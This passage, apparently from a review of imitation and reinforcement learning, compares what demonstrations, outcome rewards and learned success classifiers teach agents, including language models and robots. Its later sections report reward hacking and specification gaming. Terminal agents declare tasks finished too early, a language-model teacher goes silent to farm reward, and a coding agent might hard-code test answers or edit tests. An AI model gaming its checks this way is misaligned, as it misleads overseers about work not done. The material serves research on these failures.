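A demonstration without actions avoids the problem of copying the wrong button, but the states themselves may be out of reach. In Gangwani and Peng's *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), simulated bodies had to learn under half the normal gravity from a single recording made under normal gravity. A lighter body takes longer to come down from a stride, so it can't be where the demonstrator was at each step. These are the scores of GAIfO, which matches pairs of successive states, and of their own method, I2L:

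| Body | GAIfO, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5082 | 1518 | 5240 | 4155 |
| Ant (four legs) | 3452 | 594 | 3320 | 1617 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2121 | 1683 | 2751 | 2566 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3122 | 2995 | 4107 | 3547 |

Ordinary state matching failed on the first two bodies, lost some performance on the hopper and lost hardly any on the walker. Matching single states instead of pairs didn't reliably help. When the researchers doubled the density of Half-Cheetah's body, the score of one single-state method fell from 5974 to 923, while I2L still scored 3975.

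I2L gives the learner examples it can follow. It keeps the five of the learner's own runs whose states look most like the demonstrator's on average. The learner imitates those runs using AIRL, and a new run replaces the worst of the five if it scores higher. Because the learner made these runs itself, they are feasible and include the right actions for its body. I2L also generally beat GAIL and AIRL when those methods were given the demonstrator's actions, which are less useful under different gravity.

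Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, explain the failure with a demonstrator that crosses a grid diagonally and a learner that can only move horizontally and vertically. The learner can visit all the demonstrator's squares, but it can't make any of the demonstrator's moves. A classifier that uses moves as input can tell the two apart perfectly, so it gives the learner no useful feedback about which attempts are better.

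Their solution trains a second policy, the *advisor*, to pick an action in each demonstrated state that leads as close as possible to the demonstrator's next state. The learner then imitates the advisor. It must also learn to return to the demonstrated states when it strays, which the advisor can't do. On Half-Cheetah with a body twice as heavy, the learner earned 57% of the demonstrator's score, compared with 19% for the advisor alone. The method learned noticeably faster than its competitors in about half of 15 combinations of body and change, and roughly matched the best of them in most others. No method did well with either a four-legged robot under low gravity or a heavy humanoid.

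*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, from October 2026, deals with a larger mismatch, between a human hand and a four-legged robot with a gripper. A network learns to reconstruct the robot's own movements, and demonstrated movements count for less if the network reconstructs them badly. More movements count as the robot gains experience. The person recorded 30 demonstrations of reaching for and picking up an object, some deliberately too fast or tilted too steeply for the robot. In ten attempts for each of four target settings, the real robot picked up the object 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for plain GAIfO.

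This approach ignores impossible movements without finding substitutes, so some of the demonstrations have to be feasible. It also tests only what the body can do, so a movement that is easy on open floor still counts fully when a wall is in the way.

### The end state asks for less

These failures come from matching every state along the way. On the grid, the demonstrator might reach the far corner in four diagonal moves. The other robot needs eight moves to reach the same corner, but the target state "in the corner" applies unchanged to both robots.

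In the toy room, "at the door with the vase whole" also still describes what the person wants after someone moves the vase into the northern lane. A robot trained on that target in the new room can learn to take the middle lane. Copying the old detour breaks the vase, whether the robot copies the detour's actions or the squares it crossed.

The description of the goal carries over to a new body or room, but the skill of reaching it does not. A goal-conditioned policy trained in the old room has also learned to take the northern lane, and it needs new practice before it stops, which may break a few vases. An end state can also be impossible for a new body to reach if it includes too much detail. A robot on legs can never match a photograph of a robot on wheels, so the designers have to restrict the target to things both can achieve, such as the robot's position and the vase's condition.

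### Watching the demonstrator in several rooms

A learned reward can also carry over if the demonstrations come from more than one environment. For example, watching the demonstrator cross the room with and without the vase can show whether they took the detour to avoid the vase or because they wanted a longer walk.

Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. An environment is informative about part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change the demonstrator's behavior there. In the room without a vase, changing the reward for breaking one doesn't affect the demonstrator's behavior, so no number of demonstrations there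 can reveal that reward.

Their method first cycles through all the environments to roughly estimate the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove that after the first phase, the learner's shortfall in the worst of these environments is at most proportional to 1/N, ignoring logarithms, where N is the total number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only how long the first phase has to be. If the learner kept cycling instead, their analysis would give a bound that grows with the number of environments, because the learner would keep returning to environments where it had nothing left to learn.

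For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. It covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behavior in any of the available ones. For example, if none of the available rooms has a vase, the learner can't learn how vases affect the reward.

The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which may include actions, and that the demonstrator follows the entropy model with a known α. A demonstrator who deviates from the model adds an error in proportion to the deviation. The experiments used only worlds small enough for exact calculation. In one of them, the learner could choose among 100 mazes, and by choosing well it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. This experiment skipped the first phase, which the proofs need but which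 seems to be longer than necessary in practice. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it doesn't care about any of the squares it can reach.

Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. With a varied set of training environments, the worst shortfall (multiplied by 100, as are the figures below) was 12.6 for active choice and 19.6 for taking turns. With only one training environment, it was 24.4 for an inferred reward and 20.0 for behavioral cloning. So an inferred reward can carry over worse than copied actions if the demonstrations leave too much of it undetermined.

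### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even an agent trained on the correct reward may pursue the wrong state in new surroundings. In this failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. This differs from specification gaming, in which the reward itself is flawed.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually avoided the enemies and obstacles, ran past the coin and stopped at the end. Another agent, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, still went to that corner when the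 cheese was somewhere else.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. That fix is easy, but someone has to suspect that position is the problem. In another maze, where position was no clue to the goal, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to seek the color more than the shape.

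Even an agent rewarded for reaching states can learn to copy actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed every time. During training, it had a partner that visited them in the right order, so following the partner worked well. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing points, although it could see its own losses and would have scored better by doing nothing.

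A larger study from May 2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young), suggests that such goals are partly predictable. The researchers trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and color in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences, though their training didn't require any.

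These preferences depended on the whole history of training. Agents still valued features of their first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned less about the second object's new features.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the target's value to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and an agent first trains on a red cross. If both features are equally easy to learn, red and cross each get a value of 2. The agent then trains on a black cross, which is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training adds the remaining 2, split equally between the features, so cross rises to 3 and black to 1. Given a red ring and a black ring, this agent prefers the red one, even though its latest target was black. Training on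 the crosses in the opposite order would make it prefer the black ring.

In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents trained on one object, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order effects are real but account for little of the variation.

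A designer can't yet use the model to predict which feature a different agent will rely on. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with the yellow gem, although both groups trained agents on images with the same learning algorithm. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and trained each agent once.

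## Do large models learn more general skills from outcomes or from demonstrations?

After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers have two main ways to teach it a task. One is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is behavioral cloning with pieces of text, called tokens, as the actions. Given a question and a worked answer, training raises the probability the model assigns to each token in the answer, based on everything before it.

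In *outcome-based reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers and a program checks only the final result. In one common version, the model answers the same question eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, regardless of the reasoning they contain.

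The choice between training on outcomes and training on demonstrations only loosely resembles the choice between showing a result and showing motions. A program that accepts any correct sum applies a criterion, but nobody shows the model an example that meets it. A worked answer includes the result as well as the steps. The comparison is therefore between copying someone's steps to a result and being free to find other steps that reach it.

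### New rules for a card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They took an 11-billion-parameter model that can read text and images, trained it on two tasks, and then changed the tasks' rules.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards, using each once, to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. For example, two queens and two twos make 24 under the old rule as 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. That formula gives 28 under the new rule, so the model has to find another, such as 12 + 12 + 2 − 2.

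In the other task, the model followed written directions through a city. It gave its moves as compass directions during training and as relative directions, such as "left" and "slightly right", in the test. In separate tests, the rules stayed the same but what the model saw changed, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities.

Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computing. These are the results after each change:

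| What changed | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards as text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (cards as images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (places as text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words (street images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for direction words show the percentage of individual moves that were correct, and the other rows show success rates. The 77.8% in new cities was also a record for that benchmark. The previous best was 44.0%, from a system that relied on a closed model and specially written prompts.

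When the rules changed, most of the gap between the two methods came from fine-tuning making the model worse. In the text version of the navigation task, fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 79.5 points, while outcome training raised it by 11. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticizes many such comparisons for measuring whether a model keeps old abilities instead of whether it acquires new ones. The tests that changed the task's appearance are better evidence for outcome training, because it produced large gains there. Outcome training also made the model better at recognizing cards, while fine-tuning made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning hurt recognition because most tokens in a worked answer are about arithmetic and few name the cards.

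Outcome training didn't work without demonstrations, though. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on the card game, every run failed because the model rambled and the checking program couldn't find an answer to score. After too much fine-tuning, outcome training could no longer get the model to drop the old rule. The model also needed several tries at each problem, with feedback from the program in between. Outcome training raised its score under the new card values by 6.0 points with ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with one.

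### What changes for a robot

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, made a similar comparison with a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements of a robot arm. The simulated task was to put an object on a plate. One model was fine-tuned on 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program, and adding more didn't help. The other had a short warm-up on 140 demonstrations and then practiced the task, with a reward of 1 for placing the object and 0.1 for grasping and holding it, so its reward was mostly but not entirely based on the outcome.

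The last two columns give the drop in success relative to the same model's score under training conditions.

| Test | Fine-tuning | RL | Drop, fine-tuning | Drop, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
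| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

The model trained with RL did better on every test, but when only the appearance of the scene changed, both models' success rates fell by similar proportions. Liu and colleagues think this is because neither kind of training required the model to handle more visual variety than it had already seen.

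The difference is largest when the arm or the object isn't in its expected position. The planner's demonstrations probably never showed how to recover from a missed grasp, so the fine-tuned robot carried on after missing. The robot rewarded for results had missed many times in practice and had learned to try again. The fine-tuned robot's failure is an example of compounding error in behavioral cloning, which DAgger reduces without any reward for results. So the rewarded robot's largest advantage may come from practice rather than from the reward. Demonstrations by humans, who fumble more than a planner does, might also have narrowed the gap.

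### Can better demonstrations close the gap?

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued that fine-tuning did worse in earlier comparisons because of its data. Researchers often give both methods the same questions, but outcome training then learns from perhaps eight attempts at each question, while fine-tuning learns from one worked answer.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on math problems, then tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as planning, health care and flight booking. Its average score was 33.8 before training and 43.8 after outcome training. Fine-tuning gave these averages:

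| Who wrote the demonstrations | One correct answer per question | As many answers as outcome training used |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The outcome-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Both, in the best mixture tried | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With the larger datasets, fine-tuning matched outcome training. The best result, 44.4, came from a mixture with 90% of its answers from the outcome-trained model. Its lead over outcome training is about one standard error, and each model was trained once, so this is a tie. The two methods also tied on a second base model, at 42.6 and 42.5.

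About 98,600 of the 138,000 answers in the larger datasets were wrong, and fine-tuning trained the model to copy them as if they were right. This did less harm than one might expect. Another language model graded a sample of the wrong answers and judged the reasoning in 91% of them to be entirely or mostly correct, while a different grader put the figure at 82%. Training repeatedly on fewer answers, with about the same total computing, gave worse results, so the variety of answers mattered.

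The experiment shows that token-by-token copying can pass on general skills, but developers may still need outcome training, because the most useful demonstrations came from a model that had already been through it. Fine-tuning on the same quantity of demonstrations from the larger model alone reached only 36.7.

Answer format may also explain some of the measured generalization. On one benchmark with ten options per question, the model fine-tuned on single answers from the larger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't find answers in the required format. That benchmark and three others account for nearly nine of the ten points that outcome training added to the average score.

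### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues explain their results by *coverage*, meaning how many different solution methods the demonstrations contain. They had a language model label the methods in each answer, producing a list of 138 methods, including parity arguments and proof by contradiction. One answer per question from the outcome-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and eight answers per question covered 132. The model's attempts during outcome training covered 137.

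A model fine-tuned on answers that used only the common methods reached a correct answer with a rare method 40 times on the ten-option benchmark, compared with 108 times for a model whose data included rare methods. This supports the idea that the methods covered in the fine-tuning data affect which methods a model can use elsewhere.

Two theorems make the argument precise for a much simpler model with a single layer, trained for one step. Each question has *K* correct answers, each reached by a different method, and the prompt contains clues for all the methods. The demonstrations mostly use one method and rarely the others.

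On questions like those in training, fine-tuning and outcome training both reduce the chance of a wrong answer to at most log(K)/K. But fine-tuning favors the common method, while outcome training gives each method nearly the same probability because they all earn the same reward.

The difference matters when a test prompt contains the clue for only one method, so that only one answer is right. After outcome training, the chance of error is then at most proportional to 1/K³, whichever method it is. Fine-tuning has the same guarantee if that method makes up at least 1/log(K) of the demonstrations for the question. If the method's share is 1/K or less, the fine-tuned model is right at most half the time. Similarly, a robot in the toy room may fail when the lane north of the vase is blocked if its demonstrators nearly always went that way.

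With K = 1,000, the two thresholds are about 14.5% and 0.1%. The shares for a question can't total more than 100%, so at most six of the 1,000 methods can reach the higher threshold. Rare methods would appear if there were more demonstrations from the same source, but their share wouldn't be expected to rise. The theorem is therefore a better argument for a more even mixture of methods than for a larger dataset.

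The simple model also favors outcome training because it starts out assigning roughly equal probability to every correct answer to a question, and its training follows the exact expected reward. A real model may never try a rare method, and then it can't be rewarded for using it.

### Is it the outcome or the practice?

Outcome training differs from fine-tuning on demonstrations in its data as well as its feedback, because the model learns from answers it wrote itself (on-policy data). If that explains outcome training's advantage, specifying the result may contribute little to it.

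*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly, keeping the objective the same and changing only the source of the text. Training on text newly sampled from the current model quickly shortened the reasoning and maintained accuracy, while training on a fixed dataset shortened it only a little and substantially reduced accuracy. Neither version used a reward in its objective, so on-policy data made the difference. However, the experiment measured brevity and accuracy, not transfer to new tasks.

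Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Towards On-Policy SFT*, 2026) also attribute most of the gap in generalization to on-policy data. They adjusted the training loss and rewrote the demonstrations to be closer to what the model would write itself. The resulting models generalized better than those trained with two well-known methods that learn from recorded preferences. Those methods don't use fresh attempts by the model either, so the comparison doesn't show that the adjusted fine-tuning matches full outcome training.

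In *One-Token Rollout* (2025), the model proposes candidates for each token and gets a reward for proposing the one in the demonstration. The method improved on ordinary fine-tuning, although the reward still came from matching a demonstration, not from checking a result.

In *on-policy distillation*, the model writes a whole answer and a teacher model grades every token. This is close to DAgger, since the learner chooses the states and the teacher judges the actions. Hou and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce the forgetting that fine-tuning causes, with less data and compute than RL. It doesn't test the outcome, so if it generalized as well as outcome training after the rules changed, that would be strong evidence that practice is what matters.

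### Changing the weights instead

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, got a large improvement from fixed demonstrations, without any practice. Ordinary fine-tuning increases log π, where π is the probability the model gives a demonstrated token. The slope of log π is 1/π, so it is 2 at a probability of 0.5 and 100 at a probability of 0.01. In RL terms, fine-tuning gives a reward for matching the demonstration exactly, multiplied by 1/π. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for unstable training and for overfitting to tokens the model finds unlikely.

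Their remedy is to multiply the loss for each token by the token's current probability:

L = −E[π̄(a | s) · log π(a | s)]

Here π̄ is the same probability as π, but training treats it as a fixed number. The force is now 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the likely token and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the unlikely one.

A math model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% on five math benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 worked solutions raised its average to 18.0%, and reweighted fine-tuning raised it to 31.6%. On olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while reweighted fine-tuning raised it to 27.1%. Four other models also improved more with reweighting.

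So a large gain requires neither an outcome test nor fresh text. But the models were tested on math after training on math, which is a much smaller change than new card values. The reweighting also fits the on-policy explanation fairly well, because reducing the influence of tokens the model would rarely write makes training on demonstrations more like training on the model's own text.

Outcome training may also help by filtering out questions that are too easy or too hard, as *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues. If all attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Removing the hard examples before fine-tuning gave models that read text and images some of the same benefit, with less compute than RL. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also reports that ordinary fine-tuning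 can match or beat RL with suitable data.

Evidence from inside the models is inconclusive. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that fine-tuning quickly adds specialized internal features, while RL largely preserves those of the original model. Disabling a small set of features made the RL-trained model worse, and amplifying them helped the original model on unseen tasks. But training a model on its own text requires less change to the model, so on-policy data could produce the same pattern.

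These studies make it unlikely that specifying the result accounts for the whole advantage. The outcome test still helps by picking out which of the model's own answers are worth learning from. A cleaner experiment would have two copies of a model write their own answers, train one on a score for the result and the other on a teacher's judgment of each token, and then test both with the rules of the card game changed.

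### Which demonstrations should come first?

Developers often train models on demonstrations first and then on outcomes. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a good starting point for *terminal agents*, language models that type commands into a computer and read its output.

They gave a model with 8 billion parameters one of these starting points before outcome training:

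- no demonstrations
- 13,600 demonstrations from a narrow range of sources, mainly shell commands and bug fixes
- 13,600 demonstrations from a wide range of sources
- the full wide-ranging set of 78,000

The model with no demonstrations ended up with the lowest scores. The two sets of 13,600 demonstrations led to similar scores before outcome training, but afterwards the model that had seen diverse demonstrations scored much higher. Since the sets were the same size, the difference comes from what they contained. Yao and colleagues think stronger models may not need to train on demonstrations first, because they already have the basic skills.

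Narrow outcome training did much less damage. After fine-tuning, the agent solved 32.3% of held-out tasks. Outcome training in eight domains raised this to 53.9%, and training in only two, debugging and system administration, raised it to 49.2%. The two-domain training also raised success on data-processing tasks, which it did not include, from 29.2% to 47.7%. The held-out tasks came from the same artificial collection as the training tasks, so this shows transfer between kinds of task, but not necessarily to real work.

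Yao and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach single skills, such as writing a correct search command, while outcome training teaches the agent to combine them. They looked for 60 skills in the agent's work on 589 tasks. Outcome training hardly changed which skills tended to occur together (the correlation between the patterns before and after training was 0.83), but it did change which tasks the agent handled with similar skills (a correlation of 0.27).

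Habits such as checking the work before stopping also predicted success better than skills did. Given one solved and one unsolved task, a classifier that used habits ranked the solved one higher 74% of the time, compared with about 55% for one that used skills. But a habit that predicts success doesn't necessarily cause it. Rewarding agents for checking their work made them check more often but didn't improve their overall performance. Penalizing them for repeating the same commands did improve it.

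Diverse demonstrations also seemed to reduce specification gaming. In an earlier experiment, half the reward depended on the share of tests passed and the other half on passing all of them. An agent that passed eight of ten tests would get 0.4, and one that passed all ten would get 1. Agents that started from the narrow demonstrations learned to declare the task finished too early. Their scores rose on the training tasks but fell on outside benchmarks. With the diverse demonstrations and the same reward, the benchmark scores rose. Yao and colleagues think an agent that can do the task has less use for shortcuts. However, this comparison used the full set of 78,000 diverse demonstrations and only 13,600 narrow ones, so the improvement may come partly from the larger number.

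## Which form is easier to satisfy without doing what was meant?

Suppose the robot in the toy room learns from photographs of itself at the door. A common approach is to train a *success classifier*, a network that estimates the probability *p* that a state is a success, and to give the robot log *p* as its reward. The photographs are the positive examples, and states visited by a robot moving at random are the negative ones.

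Such a classifier can be very accurate and still make a bad reward. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the states that a robot visits when acting at random. That error rate would hardly matter for sorting photographs, but in 50,000 steps of practice the robot will encounter about 50 of these errors, and reinforcement learning makes it return to whatever scored well. As the robot improves, it also reaches states unlike any in the training data, such as a close view of a poster of a door, where the classifier's output is little better than a guess. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, point out that only negative examples covering the entire state space would fully prevent this.

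### Using the agent's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, let the agent find the missing negative examples itself. Their method, VICE, repeats three steps:

1. Let the policy act, and record what it does.
2. Train the classifier to tell these records from the success examples.
3. Improve the policy using the classifier's reward.

If the robot parks in front of the poster, views of the poster enter the training data as failures. Their score falls, and the robot has to try something else.

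The classifier has the same form as AIRL's, D = p / (p + π), where *p* is a learned score for success and π is the policy's probability of the action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π, so the agent gets the log of the learned success score plus a bonus for unpredictable actions.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with a true success signal, which gives 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. These are the average final distances from the goal over five runs, so lower is better:

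| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, seen from above | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 meters from its goal and, with the fixed classifier, made almost no progress toward it. In a version of the task that required success only once, it finished 3.93 meters away, farther than it started. VICE beat even the true signal on two tasks, probably because its score rises gradually as the agent approaches the goal.

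VICE needs a lot of success examples, though. These tasks used between 500 and 10,000, and Singh and colleagues put the usual number for images at around 50,000. They reduced the number needed by asking a person for help 25 to 75 times during training. Each time, the person saw the recent state that the classifier rated highest and said whether it really was a success. This worked better than the standard method of asking about the state whose classification is most uncertain, because agents exploit the classifier's confident mistakes. With this help, real robots learned to shelve books, drape cloth and push mugs onto a coaster in one to four hours.

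### What happens once the agent succeeds?

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes VICE as labeling every state the policy visits as a failure, including real successes. So once the robot reaches the door, the classifier gets nearly identical images with opposite labels.

In theory this does no harm. Suppose every success example shows the door, the robot spends half its time there, and training uses equal numbers of examples from each source. For a simple classifier, the best output at the door is 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67, and everywhere else it is 0. If the robot stays at the door all the time, the output there falls to 0.5, which is still higher than anywhere else.

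In practice, the classifier may tell the images apart some other way. If the photographs were taken in the morning and the robot practices in the afternoon, the classifier can learn to recognize morning light, and the robot then gets a low reward even when it stands at the door. Xu and Denil made this argument about GAIL in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019), and it applies to VICE because VICE labels the agent's data the same way.

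Their remedy treats the agent's states as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Suppose we think 30 of the agent's last 100 states were successes, and the classifier accepts 40. It also accepts 90% of the known success examples, so it should have accepted about 27 of the 30 real successes. The other 13 are probably mistakes. Training then penalizes the classifier for an estimated 13 errors instead of 40. A weakness is that someone has to supply the 30% figure, but the method did much better than a strong version of GAIL.

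The opposite problem can occur while the agent still performs poorly. A good classifier can then easily identify all its attempts as failures, and if they all score near zero, the agent has nothing to guide it. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) therefore treats regularization, which limits the classifier, as critical.

### Misleading images

A camera image may look like success when the task isn't finished. Another camera might fix this, while a better classifier using the same image might not.

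Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with rewards that came only from a model watching the video. When they reviewed the scoring errors, they found that models missed brief events, misjudged objects that the cameras showed incompletely, and gave partial credit when an object was merely near its target or lined up with it. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a similar error, in which Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks for putting a toy monkey on a towel when the final image showed it held above the towel. The two positions are hard to tell apart from some angles. Because training reinforces whatever scored well, a robot can learn to repeat such near misses without intending to deceive anyone.

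General-purpose models made poor judges. Robots trained on rewards from GPT-5 reached at least 50% success on 7 of the 40 tasks, and those trained on rewards from Gemini 3 Pro did so on 5. In most of the failures, the model predicted high progress but the robot rarely succeeded. Schroeder and colleagues trained their own judge partly on videos of things going wrong, and robots using it reached 50% on 24 tasks. A version trained only on expert videos was much easier to exploit, because it overrated states that looked close to the goal. VICE uses negative examples to address the same weakness.

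A stricter threshold for success can help. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. This works well for filtering recordings, but an agent that trains against the judge for long enough may still find failures that score above the threshold. In one example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without ever completing the task.

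### Opening the wrong drawer

Errors in a classifier are harder to notice when the agent is also getting better at the real task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. They compared training it on scores from Robometer, a model that judges robot videos, with training it on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open. A "wrong drawer" failure means the robot opened the upper drawer but not the middle one.

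| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% |

Someone who looked only at the success rate would think training on Robometer was going well. The same thing happened on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%.

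Robometer also passes the usual test of a classifier. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures are easy to spot because the robot hardly achieves anything. When the failure is an open upper drawer, Robometer scores the real success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance.

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Opening the wrong drawer scored much higher than a typical attempt, so training replaced low-scoring failures with attempts that opened either the right drawer or the wrong one. This happened even though the right drawer scored slightly higher on average.

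This suggests running the starting policy before training and labeling its attempts to see whether any unwanted outcome scores better than the outcomes it would replace. Luo and colleagues found that this check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. For example, they predicted which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

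The corrected images in the last row of the table come from a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the computer puts every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it started, makes new images and has Robometer score them. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. Withholding the reward whenever another drawer moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers.

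### A correct test with a loophole

Even a test that makes no mistakes can accept things its designers didn't want. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student, played by another copy of the model. Each student reply earned the teacher a reward from 0 to 1, depending on how positive it was. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing back. An empty reply is neutral and scores 0.5, and silent turns are short, so the teacher could collect that reward many times before the conversation reached its length limit. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns.

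It was reasonable for the scoring program to rate silence as neutral. The mistake was using positive replies to measure good teaching. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching above the silent teacher's 89% of the time.

Software tests have the same kind of loophole. If a coding agent has to write a sorting program that passes three tests, it can write one that recognizes the three test lists and returns the expected answers. The tests are correct, but the program can't sort any other list. More tests would help, unless the agent can edit them. The terminal agents of Yao and colleagues that learned to declare tasks finished too early found this kind of loophole.

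### Braking because of the brake light

Behavioral cloning puts much less pressure on an agent to cheat. The network is trained to predict the actions in fixed recordings, and it never tries out actions to see which score well. If nobody in the recordings parks in front of a poster, the training does not push the robot to do so. But a clone can still meet its criterion, predicting the demonstrator's actions, without learning what the demonstrator was responding to.

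de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on during almost every moment of braking, so a network can predict braking very well by looking at the light. On the road, the car won't brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and the light stays off because the car isn't braking. With the dashboard covered, the same kind of network has to look at the pedestrian, and it drives well. This is *causal confusion*: the clone takes something that accompanies the action for its cause. Goal misgeneralization is a similar mistake about what to pursue.

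They tested this by adding the previous action to the input in several simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, for example, this made the clone better at predicting the demonstrator's actions and worse at playing. They also cite an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, in which some of the clones could see where the car had recently been:

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
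|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The clones with more information had lower prediction error but drove about half as far as the others, so a designer who chose by prediction error would pick a worse driver.

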